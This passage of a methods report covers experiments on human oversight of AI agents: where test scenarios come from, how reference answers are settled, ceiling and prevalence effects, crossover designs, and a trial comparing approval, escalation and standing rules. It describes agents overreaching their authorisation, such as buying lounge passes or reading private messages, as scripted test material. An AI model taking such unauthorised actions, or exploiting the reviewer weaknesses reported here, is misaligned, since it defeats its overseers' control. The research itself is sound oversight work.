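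Each reviewer sees six bad scenarios at each level, which is still too few to score an individual at that level, because a single decision moves their block rate by 17 percentage points. Estimates for each level therefore come from pooling many reviewers. More scenarios would help, but at three minutes each, 36 already take 108 minutes, and attention fades well before that. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* notes that researchers first saw detection decline over a 30-minute session in radar operators during the Second World War. Breaks help, as does giving each reviewer a different order so that the same scenarios do not always come last.

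Reviewers may also learn to recognise bad scenarios by some irrelevant feature, such as their length. To prevent this, experimenters can write an acceptable and an unacceptable version of every scenario and show each reviewer only one. This doubles the number of versions to 72, but any telltale feature of the setting then appears equally often with good and bad work.

### Where scenarios come from

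Experimenters can take scenarios from recorded agent runs, insert defects into working code, or script an agent's actions from scratch. Reference answers tend to be least certain for the most realistic of these sources.

| Source | Realism | Certainty of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded agent runs | High, since a real agent made the errors on a real request | Low until judges examine each run, and they may overlook faults |
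| Inserted defects | Mixed, with real code and an artificial flaw | High for the inserted flaw, lower for the rest of the code |
| Scripted actions | Lowest, since the experimenter invents task and action | High if the task states its limits |

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) built tests for coding agents from recorded runs. They collected 20,000 anonymised records of people using coding agents in June and July 2026, identified 14,603 as involving code, and narrowed them to 129 tasks. A record contains what the agent's tools returned but not the complete state of the user's files, so they had to rebuild each workspace. They then reran the original tool calls in the rebuilt workspaces and had a model score how closely the results matched the recorded ones. The average score was 0.92 out of 1. The same method could supply scenarios for oversight experiments, but mostly at the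 low and medium consequence levels, because a random sample of ordinary use will contain few catastrophes.

The best-known comparison of inserted and natural defects is OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, in which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could write useful critiques of ChatGPT's code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into one set of test cases and describe each bug as if they had found it in code review. They also asked the contractors to check that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. Another set contained natural errors that a person had already spotted while rating ChatGPT's answers.

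Graders preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs and in over 80% on inserted bugs. Part of the gap may come from training, since the model had learned mostly from inserted bugs. Results from an oversight experiment could likewise overstate a model reviewer's performance if the test bugs resemble the ones it was trained on.

The inserted bugs were also harder to catch and more severe on average, so difficulty and consequence varied together. The natural set left out any defects that the original rater had missed, so the comparison does not show that inserted bugs are harder to catch than natural ones in general. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs differ a lot from a model's own errors, and that their short snippets do not represent the work of future agents.

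*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) found that the bugs models produce generally differ from human ones. The exceptions were misread requirements and missing corner cases, which resembled human errors and were harder to diagnose and fix, so these two types are sensible choices for inserting by hand. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) has since compiled the first systematic review, and the 2026 benchmarks of harmful and out-of-scope actions have moved from snippets to whole agent runs. No study appears to have repeated OpenAI's comparison using human reviewers and changes of the size agents now submit. Until one does, experimenters should include both inserted and natural defects and report the results separately. They should also spread the sources across consequence levels as far as they can. If all the low-level scenarios are recordings and all the high-level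 ones are scripts, a difference between levels may only be a difference between sources.

### Settling the reference answers

For inserted defects, a hidden test can supply most of the reference answer, provided it fails on the defective version and passes on the original. For overreach, experimenters compare the action with a written statement of what the task authorised, so the verdict is only as reliable as that statement. *Overeager Coding Agents* restricts its automatic verdicts to cases where someone can list the limits of authorisation before the run.

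Recorded runs need human judges. Shi and colleagues had two people independently score each piece of work and give reasons. A third person then reviewed the work and both sets of reasons and assigned the final score. An oversight experiment can do the same with "approve" and "block", then keep the answers fixed. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* warns that experts "may all agree and also be wrong", but it also cites evidence that expert consensus gives more accurate answers than the alternatives.

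Acceptable scenarios need the same scrutiny, because code that one person has passed may still be bad. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, second raters who saw its critique judged in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of flawless-rated answers. If an "acceptable" scenario contains an unnoticed defect, the most careful reviewers, who find it and block the code, will be scored as making false blocks.

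People may disagree with a scenario's reference answer even when the rule is clear. One of Yan's overreach actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The task had not requested the call, so the reference answer was to block it. But participants approved 98 of the 109 requests to make it, far more than for any other overreach action. They may have overlooked the limits of the task or simply thought the call was a good idea. Among participants who decided on every action, including the call raised the approval rate for overreach from 32% to 40%.

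When judges disagree about a scenario before the study, the best remedy is usually to rewrite the task. For example, adding "do not contact anyone" would settle the disagreement about the airport call. If the disagreement persists, experimenters can drop the scenario or keep it in a separate group that does not count towards H or F. They should not remove scenarios after seeing the results, because they could then choose removals that favour one procedure. If a problem emerges only from the reviewers' answers, experimenters can report the analysis with and without the scenario.

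### When every reviewer gets it right

Scenarios whose correct answers are certain are often too easy. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, encountered this problem when they tested ways of presenting an agent's proposed change. Their review tool, Consensus Control, links each change to the project's commitments and the evidence for them. Ten experienced researchers and developers used it on their own projects for three days, then took part in a separate text-only comparison.

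The comparison presented the same facts in three formats. The first gave fragments from the original sources, such as the request, the policy and the test summary. The second organised the facts into a ledger with cross-links, and the third added an index of how the records were connected. Each participant judged two cases in all three formats, giving 60 responses. One case would have exposed private fields in a public export. In the other, an agent had prepared a change against an outdated version of the project and set a batch limit too high. Graders did not know which participant or format each response came from. They checked whether the person had identified the relevant constraint, judged whether the evidence was sufficient for approval, chosen a suitable decision and named who had the authority to make it.

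Participants scored 18 out of 20 with the source fragments and 20 out of 20 with each of the other two versions. One person lost both points by labelling the evidence "adequate" because it was adequate for rejecting the change, when the label was supposed to mean adequate for approving it. That person's reasons were right both times, so all three versions score 20 out of 20 when graded on reasons. Nobody approved a change that needed intervention. Median ratings of mental demand were also similar, at 48.3, 47.1 and 47.9 out of 100. Wang and colleagues did not measure how long people took, so the versions may have differed in speed. The durations they report are for an automated pipeline.

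This is a ceiling effect, in which scores are too close to the maximum for a difference to appear, so the result does not show that the three versions work equally well. Even 20 correct answers from 20 unrelated decisions would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and these answers are weaker evidence because they came from ten people judging the same two cases.

Wang and colleagues had good reason to expect a ceiling effect. In an earlier pilot, the same ten people had judged six cases, including the two used in the comparison, and all 60 responses received full marks. By the end of the comparison, each participant had judged each of those two cases four times. The pilot had three cases to approve and three that needed intervention, but both cases in the comparison needed intervention. A reviewer who objected to everything would therefore have made no wrong decisions,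 and the comparison could not have detected a version that led people to block good work. Wang and colleagues describe the study as a way to calibrate their tasks and measurements, and conclude that detecting differences between the versions will require harder cases with less of the information summarised in advance.

Easy scenarios can make a real difference between oversight procedures hard to detect. Suppose one procedure raises d′, the signal detection measure of how well reviewers tell bad work from good, by 0.5, and reviewers keep a neutral threshold. On easy scenarios, an increase in d′ from 4.0 to 4.5 raises the share of bad work they catch from 97.7% to 98.8%. On harder scenarios, an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 raises it from 77% to 84%. That gap is more than six times as large, so a study of ordinary size has a much better chance of detecting it.

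### Piloting for difficulty

A pilot shows which scenarios are too easy. For a final set of 36, experimenters might write 50 or 60 candidates. They give these to people from the same pool as the main study's reviewers, but who will not take part in that study, and record how many judge each scenario correctly. Scenarios that everyone gets right contribute almost nothing to a comparison of procedures, though a few can be used to check whether reviewers are paying attention. A scenario that everyone gets wrong may be very hard, but the reference answer may also be wrong or reviewers may lack necessary information. Asking reviewers for their reasons helps distinguish these explanations.

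Pilots are too small to measure difficulty precisely. If seven of ten people catch a defect, the rate in the wider pool could plausibly be from 40% to 90%. An estimate that rough is good enough to sort scenarios into easy, moderate and hard, but not to match them closely across levels. Acceptable scenarios need piloting too, and some should look suspicious, because reviewers will make few false blocks under any procedure if good work always looks clean.

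Selecting scenarios for difficulty can also bias the comparison between oversight procedures. If experimenters pilot scenarios only with review of the finished change and keep the defects people miss, they will collect defects that are hard to see in a diff, and plan approval will look better than it should. They can avoid this by piloting every candidate scenario under all the procedures and applying the same selection rule to the combined results.

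Published studies should state the rule they used to choose scenarios. Medical researchers often don't explain how they chose their cases. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* reviewed studies in which several clinicians read the same set of cases. In 34 of them, the researchers selected cases by a criterion beyond the disease itself, such as difficulty, but only 18 explained how.

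### Bad work is rarer in practice

Half of the 36 scenarios contain bad work, a far higher share than in everyday use, so H and F may not hold in practice. Studies of code review don't seem to have settled how much reviewers' behavior changes when bad work is rare, but researchers have long studied how people search images for rare targets.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the original laboratory result, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *How one block of trials influences the next* attributes most, but not all, of this effect to a shift in threshold. People need more evidence before they report a rare target, so misses rise and false alarms usually fall. They also give up searching sooner. Lapses in attention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout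 and colleagues (2026) linked them to misses of rare targets in a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1% of cases, up from about 0.3%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

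Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven were clearly visible. But besides the difference in cancer frequency, the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but the design cannot rule out that some other difference between the settings affected the results.

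Other studies found little or no effect on accuracy. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Gur and others in which the frequency of disease did not change the area under the curve, a measure of how well readers separate diseased from healthy cases. Readers' thresholds may still have shifted, and a later reanalysis of the data found signs that they did. *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, a collection of conference abstracts, mentions eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays in which readers who expected more disease looked for longer but were no more accurate. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies by Reed and colleagues in which 22 radiologists read sets of 30 X-rays, half of them abnormal. The researchers varied only how many abnormal X-rays they told the readers to expect. Readers spent an average of 8 to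 10 seconds on a normal image when they expected 30% to be abnormal and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 73%. If code reviewers react similarly, an experiment with a lot of bad work will overstate the time a procedure needs, even if it measures accuracy correctly.

Feedback may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices classifying blood cells adjusted their thresholds to the true frequency of blast cells only when they learned whether each answer was right. Code reviewers rarely get such feedback quickly. A short experiment without feedback might therefore show no effect of rarity, although months of uneventful approvals could still change how people review.

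Findings from visual search don't transfer directly to code review, because looking for a shape in an image takes seconds, while reading a diff involves following an argument. Approving a stream of short commands is probably closer to visual search than reviewing a finished change is, so the rarity of bad work may reduce detection more when people approve every action. If so, an experiment in which half the work is bad would make approving every action look more effective than it is.

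The same problem is worse for automated review with escalation, because escalation changes how often the person sees bad work. Suppose 1% of actions are bad and a second model escalates 90% of those and 5% of the good ones. About 15% of the actions that reach the reviewer are then bad, compared with 1% for someone who approves every action. If people miss a larger share of bad actions when those are rare, escalation has an advantage in practice. In an experiment where half the actions are bad, the figures become 95% and 50%. Bad actions are then common for both reviewers, so most of that advantage could disappear.

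Experimenters can't easily match the everyday rate of bad scenarios when that rate is low. At a rate of 1%, an experiment with 18 bad scenarios would need 1,800 scenarios in total, or 90 hours of review at three minutes each. Some medical researchers instead use an even mix of cases and tell the image readers, as in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, where readers knew that about half the cases were malignant. This gives all the readers the same expectation, though it still differs from what they would expect at work.

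A more informative option is to test each procedure at two base rates of bad scenarios. Every reviewer judges 60 scenarios, with the same six bad ones in the same positions. For half the reviewers, 24 of the other 54 are also bad, which makes the base rate 50%. For the rest, all 54 are acceptable, so the rate is 10%. The experimenters compare only decisions on the six shared bad scenarios and on acceptable scenarios that both groups saw. If one procedure leads at 50% but loses its lead at 10%, the 50% result is a poor guide to everyday use. If it leads at both, the case for it is stronger, though 10% is probably still well above what most teams see.

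## Experiments in which each reviewer meets every condition

Experimenters have to decide which reviewers judge which scenarios, under which procedure and in what order. The usual within-reviewer design is the crossover, in which every reviewer uses all the procedures but different reviewers use them in different orders. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Vegas, Apa and Juristo, 2016) reports that 68 of the 124 experiments with human participants found in three years of leading journals and conferences were crossovers.

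A crossover experiment in which 20 reviewers each use two procedures produces 20 scores per procedure, while a between-group design would need 40 reviewers to produce as many. The crossover also largely cancels out differences in skill between reviewers, which can be large. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

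### How one procedure affects the next

In a crossover, the order of the procedures can bias the results. Reviewers improve as they learn the interface and the kinds of errors the agent makes, but they also get tired. Both effects depend on how long a person has been working, whichever procedure they are using. If everyone used procedure A before procedure B, practice would make B look better than it is, and fatigue would make it look worse.

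Carry-over depends on which procedure came first. Vegas and colleagues give the example of programmers who learn to write tests before code and then switch to writing them afterwards. They may still think about test cases before they program, so their results with the second method partly reflect the first. Mood can carry over too, for instance when someone who has struggled with an unfamiliar programming language starts the next task discouraged. Medical researchers often limit carry-over by waiting for one drug to leave the body before giving another, but reviewers can't unlearn a way of reading code.

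Reviewers who use two procedures in one afternoon may also guess what the experimenters are comparing, and may try harder with the procedure that looks new. Changing the order of the procedures does not prevent this. Experimenters can describe the study in general terms, avoid presenting either procedure as new, and ask reviewers at the end what they thought the study was about.

This invented example shows what balancing the order can fix. Suppose reviewers block 60% of bad work under procedure A and 70% under procedure B, so B's true lead is 10 percentage points. Practice adds 10 points to whichever procedure comes second. Half the reviewers start with A and half with B, and the analyst averages B's lead over the two halves. In two of the table's rows, carry-over adds another 8 points.

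| | A first, then B | B first, then A | Estimated lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | A 60%, B 80% | B 70%, A 70% | 10 points |
| Practice, and equal carry-over from A and B | A 60%, B 88% | B 70%, A 78% | 10 points |
| Practice, and carry-over from B only | A 60%, B 80% | B 70%, A 78% | 6 points |

Practice cancels out because it helps B in one half and A in the other. Carry-over cancels only if both procedures produce the same amount. In general,

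estimated lead of B = true lead of B + (c_A − c_B) / 2

where c_A is the change that earlier use of A causes in later work under B, and c_B is the change that earlier use of B causes in later work under A. In the last row, c_A is 0 and c_B is 8, so the estimate is 4 points too low.

Experimenters can test for unequal carry-over, but the test is unreliable in a single study. Vegas and colleagues cite an analysis of 324 two-treatment crossover trials that used a 10% significance threshold, at which about 32 trials would show carry-over by chance alone. The analysis found 37 for one outcome and 34 for another. A positive result in one trial could therefore easily be a false alarm, while a small trial can miss real carry-over. With only the orders AB and BA, the analyst also can't tell carry-over from other causes. For example, nervousness in the first session could do more harm under the harder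 procedure. Adding groups that use A twice or B twice helps to separate these causes, but people in those groups never compare the two procedures.

If strong carry-over seems likely, it is safer to give each procedure to a separate group. An analyst who suspects carry-over only after the experiment can compare results from the first procedure each reviewer used, since no earlier procedure could have affected them. However, this discards half the data and loses the advantage of comparing reviewers with themselves.

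Few software engineering researchers take these precautions. None of the 38 crossover papers that Vegas and colleagues assessed dealt properly with carry-over, and the two that mentioned it confused it with learning or fatigue. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) examined 67 later experiments from papers that cited the earlier advice. Only about 3% included carry-over in the analysis. The median experiment had 21 participants.

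### Choosing the orders

The weakest design gives every participant the conditions in the same order. Vegas and colleagues describe an experiment in which all participants used a conventional programming method for two sets of requirements and then test-driven development for the other six. Any improvement under the second method could have come from practice.

Choosing the order at random for each reviewer removes this bias on average, but in small samples the two orders often get unequal numbers of reviewers. If experimenters toss a coin for each of 12 reviewers, they get six in each order only 23% of the time. About 15% of the time, at least nine reviewers have the same order. If nine start with A and three with B, a practice gain of 10 points adds 5 points to B's measured advantage over A, unless the analyst averages each order separately and then averages the two results. Counterbalancing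 avoids the problem by assigning equal numbers of reviewers to each order and randomizing only who gets which order.

Three procedures can follow one another in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. To save effort, experimenters sometimes use only the three rotations ABC, BCA and CAB. These put each procedure in each position once, so the effects of practice and fatigue balance out. But B comes directly after A in two of these orders and never directly after C. If A is plan approval and makes reviewers more alert to what the agent intended, B gets all the benefit. With all six orders, each procedure directly follows each of the others twice.

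| Ordering of three procedures | Practice and fatigue | Carry-over from the procedure just before |
|---|---|---|
| Same order for everyone | Mixed up with the procedures | Mixed up with the procedures |
| Random order for each person | Balanced on average, often uneven in small samples | Balanced on average, often uneven in small samples |
| Three rotations, equal numbers | Balanced | Unbalanced |
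| All six orders, equal numbers | Balanced | Every pairing equally common, so the analyst can estimate it |

The six orders make it possible to estimate how much each procedure affects the next, but they do not remove this carry-over. If the effects differ between procedures, a plain average can still be wrong.

Reviewers also need different scenarios under each procedure, because they would remember a scenario they had already judged. If one set of scenarios is easier than another, the procedure used with it will look better. Experimenters therefore vary which set is paired with which procedure, as well as the order of the procedures. Two procedures and two sets give four combinations of order and pairing. Three procedures can be ordered in six ways, and three sets can be rotated across them in three ways. This gives 18 combinations, so the number of reviewers should be a multiple of 18.

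### Blocks and mixed sequences

Experiments on oversight procedures usually work best in blocks, where a reviewer handles all the scenarios for one procedure before starting the next. Standing rules and plan approval need some setting up, and a reviewer who switched after every scenario would spend much of the session remembering what to do. Blocks are also closer to ordinary work, where people keep the same procedure for weeks. If the blocks take place on different days, reviewers may discuss the scenarios in between, which is another reason to vary who gets which set of scenarios.

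Experimenters should mix good and bad work within each block, because a reviewer will soon reject everything after six bad changes in a row and may stop reading after six good ones. They should also mix consequence levels and types of defect. Small changes to what reviewers see, such as a plain description next to a command, can also vary between scenarios if reviewers can use them without new instructions. The drawback of mixing is that each decision may affect the next, so experimenters need to record what each reviewer saw just before every scenario.

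The order of files within a single scenario matters too. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that files shown later received fewer review comments. They then asked 106 people to review a change of five files with two planted defects, one in the first file and one in the last. About half of the participants saw those two files in swapped positions.

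One of the two defects was a condition that left out a boundary case. Participants found it in 34 of 56 reviews when its file came first and in 18 of 50 when it came last, so the odds of finding it were 64% lower in the last position. The other defect was a missing "break" statement. Participants found it in 26 of 50 reviews when its file came first and in 24 of 56 when it came last, a difference that chance could explain. The first file was also on screen longer, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last. Around three quarters of participants thought file position had not affected them, so asking reviewers is a poor way to check for order effects.

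*Does Order Matter?* (2026) found a similar pattern in merged code, where later files were somewhat more likely to contain bugs that reviewers had missed. Such bugs were common at every position. The data came from existing records, not an experiment, so differences between the files may explain part of the pattern. Still, an experimenter who always plants the flaw in the last file will underestimate what reviewers can find. Varying the flaw's position across reviewers avoids this.

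### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

Dissanayake and colleagues gave each of their 36 participants six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each task, the participant asked an agent to write one function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass hidden checks before they could hand it in, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic behaviour.

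Each round had one task with correct code, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. A comment beside the failed checks explained the visible failure. In a billing task, for example, the code with the silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The experimenters balanced the order of the three conditions, and the published counts are consistent with six people in each of the six possible orders. Participants had the same order in both rounds and saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second round.

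Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the experimenters had a usable outcome, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond the compulsory checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40, and this produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they did not recognise what the evidence meant.

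Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped them find defects, but they also needed time to repair what they found. Requiring reviewers to spend ten minutes on every change might therefore not raise the catch rate.

### Practice or feedback between rounds

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Easier tasks probably do not explain the improvement, because the experimenters varied which task set came first and the difference remained after they adjusted for the task. Participants did extra checking in 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second. The largest increase was in how often they recognised the defect, from 31% to 54%.

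By the second round, participants had practised on three tasks, but they had also learned how their solutions had done. One participant said that failing a task they thought had gone well made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly afterwards. The repeated order could also have helped, because anyone who learned that their second solution was faulty had a reason to check the fifth most closely.

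Every participant had the practice, the feedback and the repeated order together, so no analysis of these data can separate their effects. Counterbalancing can't separate them either, because the second round always has to follow the first. A future experiment could show the first-round results to a random half of the participants and give the others a break of the same length. Both halves would have had the same practice, so the difference between them in the second round would estimate the effect of the feedback. If feedback explains most of the gain, telling reviewers what they missed would be an easy addition to any oversight procedure.

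### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make people check the next task more closely. Overall, participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a first failure, because half of the "before" defects were in the second round, after everyone had encountered a visible failure in the first.

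The researchers split the silent defects that followed a visible failure by whether a correct task came in between. Participants caught 12 of the 24 that came directly after the failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a correct task. A test that accounted for each person contributing more than one task gave a p-value of 0.046, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time. One interpretation is that a failure makes people more careful and a single success relaxes them again.

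The evidence for this is limited. The 11 tasks came from just six people. Even if they had come from 11 different people, one catch in 11 tasks would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 41%. With two catches instead of one, a simple test on the task counts would no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The published figures also disagree slightly. The counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13 catches out of 35, or 37%, but the overall figure of 40% requires 14.

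The tasks differed in difficulty, which makes the finding harder to interpret. Participants caught the silent defect in 9 of 12 attempts at the billing task but only 1 of 12 at a task about merging class times. A group that happened to get more of the hard tasks would look less careful even if spacing had no effect. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for each task's average catch rate, but those averages come from about 12 attempts each, and the paper names only two tasks that appeared in both groups.

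The defect's position in the round could also explain the result. When a correct task came between the failure and the silent defect, the defect was always the last task in the round, and participants may have been tired or in a hurry by then. In the other group, it was sometimes the second task. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive and ask for larger studies that vary the timing independently. Such a study could put the same silent defect at the same position for everyone and randomly vary how many correct tasks separate it from the last visible failure.

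### Two studies of web agents

Two other within-reviewer studies concern agents that browse the web, so their results may not transfer to code. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether supervising an agent protects people from manipulative website designs, such as boxes ticked in advance or confusingly worded questions. They built 16 websites, each with one such design. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight recorded runs by Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent. Participants could pause the recording, let it play to approve the agent's actions, or skip it to disagree. A rotating plan balanced the order of the tasks and of the two conditions.

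Averaged over the 16 designs, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. According to the paper's text, supervision helped with 14 of the designs, but its table shows that avoidance rates when supervising were higher for ten, equal for four and lower for two. Each participant saw each website only once, so the two rates for any one design come from different groups of only about ten to twelve people. With supervision, the rate rose from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes but fell from 40% to 25% for sites that pushed people to register.

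The agent probably accounts for some of the improvement. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants who just let the recording play could therefore do well on many of the sites. Participants also often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Every website contained a manipulation, so the study could not show how often that caution would have interrupted acceptable work.

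Tang and colleagues did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation, but in a questionnaire after every task they asked whether people had noticed any and how deceptive the design seemed, so most participants would probably have worked out the topic after a few rounds. Balancing the order spreads this extra suspicion over both conditions, but the suspicion can still make people look more alert than they would be at home. Asking about manipulation only at the end would have avoided this, but the answers would have been less detailed.

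In an exploratory study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people use three different displays of what a web agent had done. Each person used the displays in random order, but each display had its own three questions. With a list of requirements and assumptions, participants identified 65% of the agent's wrong answers, compared with 39% with a flowchart. The flowchart may be a worse display, or its questions may have been harder, and randomizing the order could not show which explanation was right.

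The researchers fixed this in their final study by balancing which tasks went with which display. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the existing display and four with a new one built around the requirements and assumptions. Half the answers shown with each display were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (72.9%) with the existing display and 37 of 48 (77.1%) with the new one. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the difference of two came entirely from correct answers they rejected with the existing display.

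Participants were about 41 seconds faster for each wrong answer they spotted (230 seconds against 271), but the margin of error includes zero. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the agent's task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. A reviewer with less time would have to rely more on what the display showed.

### Confidence and actual detection

If reviewers knew when they were likely to have missed something, a team could send only those cases for a second check, but the results so far are discouraging. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants after each task to rate their confidence that the code met all the requirements, from 1 to 5. Of the 43 missed silent defects for which there was a rating, 34 were in code that participants had rated 4 or 5. A second check of everything rated 3 or lower would have reached only the other nine. Confidence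 ratings were no better at identifying missed defects in the second round, after participants had seen their earlier results.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught. People who gave themselves higher ratings overall did not generally check more. A between-group study with one rating per person could not have found this pattern. However, participants gave the ratings after the task, so those who had found a defect already had evidence that they had been thorough.

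The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that a display can raise confidence without improving detection. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the existing display and 4.82 with the new one. This comparison is weaker than the main one because it includes only the 11 misses under each display, which may come from different people and tasks. Balanced ordering keeps the displays comparable across all decisions, but not within a subset selected because the decisions were wrong. Confidence also rose among people who correctly rejected a wrong answer, from 3.54 to 4.23, so a high rating under the new display did little to distinguish caught errors from missed ones.

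## Comparing separate groups under a preregistered plan

Some pairs of procedures are very likely to cause unequal carry-over, so experimenters test them on separate groups. A person who writes standing rules first has already thought about which kinds of action worry them, and will draw on that when answering prompts later. A person who answers 18 prompts first learns what the agent tends to try and can write rules to match.

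Comparing separate groups requires a much larger study than a crossover does. If r is the correlation between a reviewer's scores under the two procedures, a between-group study needs 2 / (1 − r) times as many reviewers as a crossover to estimate the difference equally precisely. With r = 0.5, a between-group study needs 80 reviewers to match a crossover with 20.

### Assigning people at random

A computer can randomly assign a procedure to each person who signs up, but in a small study the groups may end up unequal in size or experience. Experimenters reduce this risk by sorting people into strata, such as junior and senior developers, and randomizing within each stratum in small blocks.

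Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, used this method for a one-day trial at an Indian IT services firm. The trial tested access to AI coding tools, but the method would also work for testing oversight. They sorted 6,806 employees by type of role and length of service. Experts and developers had a one-in-five chance of working without AI and a two-in-five chance of getting each of two sets of AI models. In a block of five, for example, one person works without AI and two get each set, in random order, so the split is exact after every fifth person. Of the 1,537 experts, 307 were assigned to work without AI, and 614 and 616 were assigned to the two sets of models.

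The person enrolling participants must not know which procedure comes next. A recruiter who knows that assignments come in blocks of five and has seen four can work out the fifth, and might save it for a keen colleague. Usually, a computer prevents this by revealing the procedure only after the participant has enrolled. In the trial by Bennett and colleagues, participants learned their own condition when they first logged in, and the researchers did not tell them what the other groups had.

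Dropout can also make the groups differ. If impatient reviewers abandon a procedure because setup takes a long time, those who remain will be more patient than those in the other group. Bennett and colleagues expected only about 5,000 of the 6,806 employees to attend, but no employee knew their condition before logging in, so it could not have affected who stayed away. They include everyone assigned to a condition in their main analysis and score a task with no submission as zero.

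### Yan's trial of three procedures

In August 2026 Yan compared approval of every action, automated review with escalation, and standing rules. The trial used everyday errands instead of coding, and its 113 participants were US residents from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and planning afterwards. The study took about 11 minutes on average, including the questionnaires. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. All participants saw the same description of each action.

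People in the first group allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. For the second group, a language model reviewed every action before the study began. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions, all required by the tasks, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

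| | Approval of every action | Automated review with escalation | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total intervention time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Each person had seven chances to block overreach, so about 1.4 more unauthorised actions per person went ahead in the rules group. The rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the escalation group (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple tests. The approval group completed 94.1% of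 the required actions and the escalation group completed 96.9%. Completion was also high in the rules group.

The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 without reliably saving time. The estimated saving was 12.9 seconds per person, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Yan's totals imply that people spent about 31 seconds writing rules and 98 seconds answering prompts. They spent about 45 seconds less on prompts than the first group, but writing the rules took up most of that time. At this rate, the rules would save as much time as they took to write after about 13 actions, so a longer trial might show a clear saving.

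### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. One reason may be that the categories were too broad. Before the task, each participant judged two examples from each category. The two answers differed in 66 of the 140 cases, and 53 of those became "ask" rules. But breadth doesn't explain all the "ask" rules. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach in that category, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", since they could not know in advance what the assistant would try.

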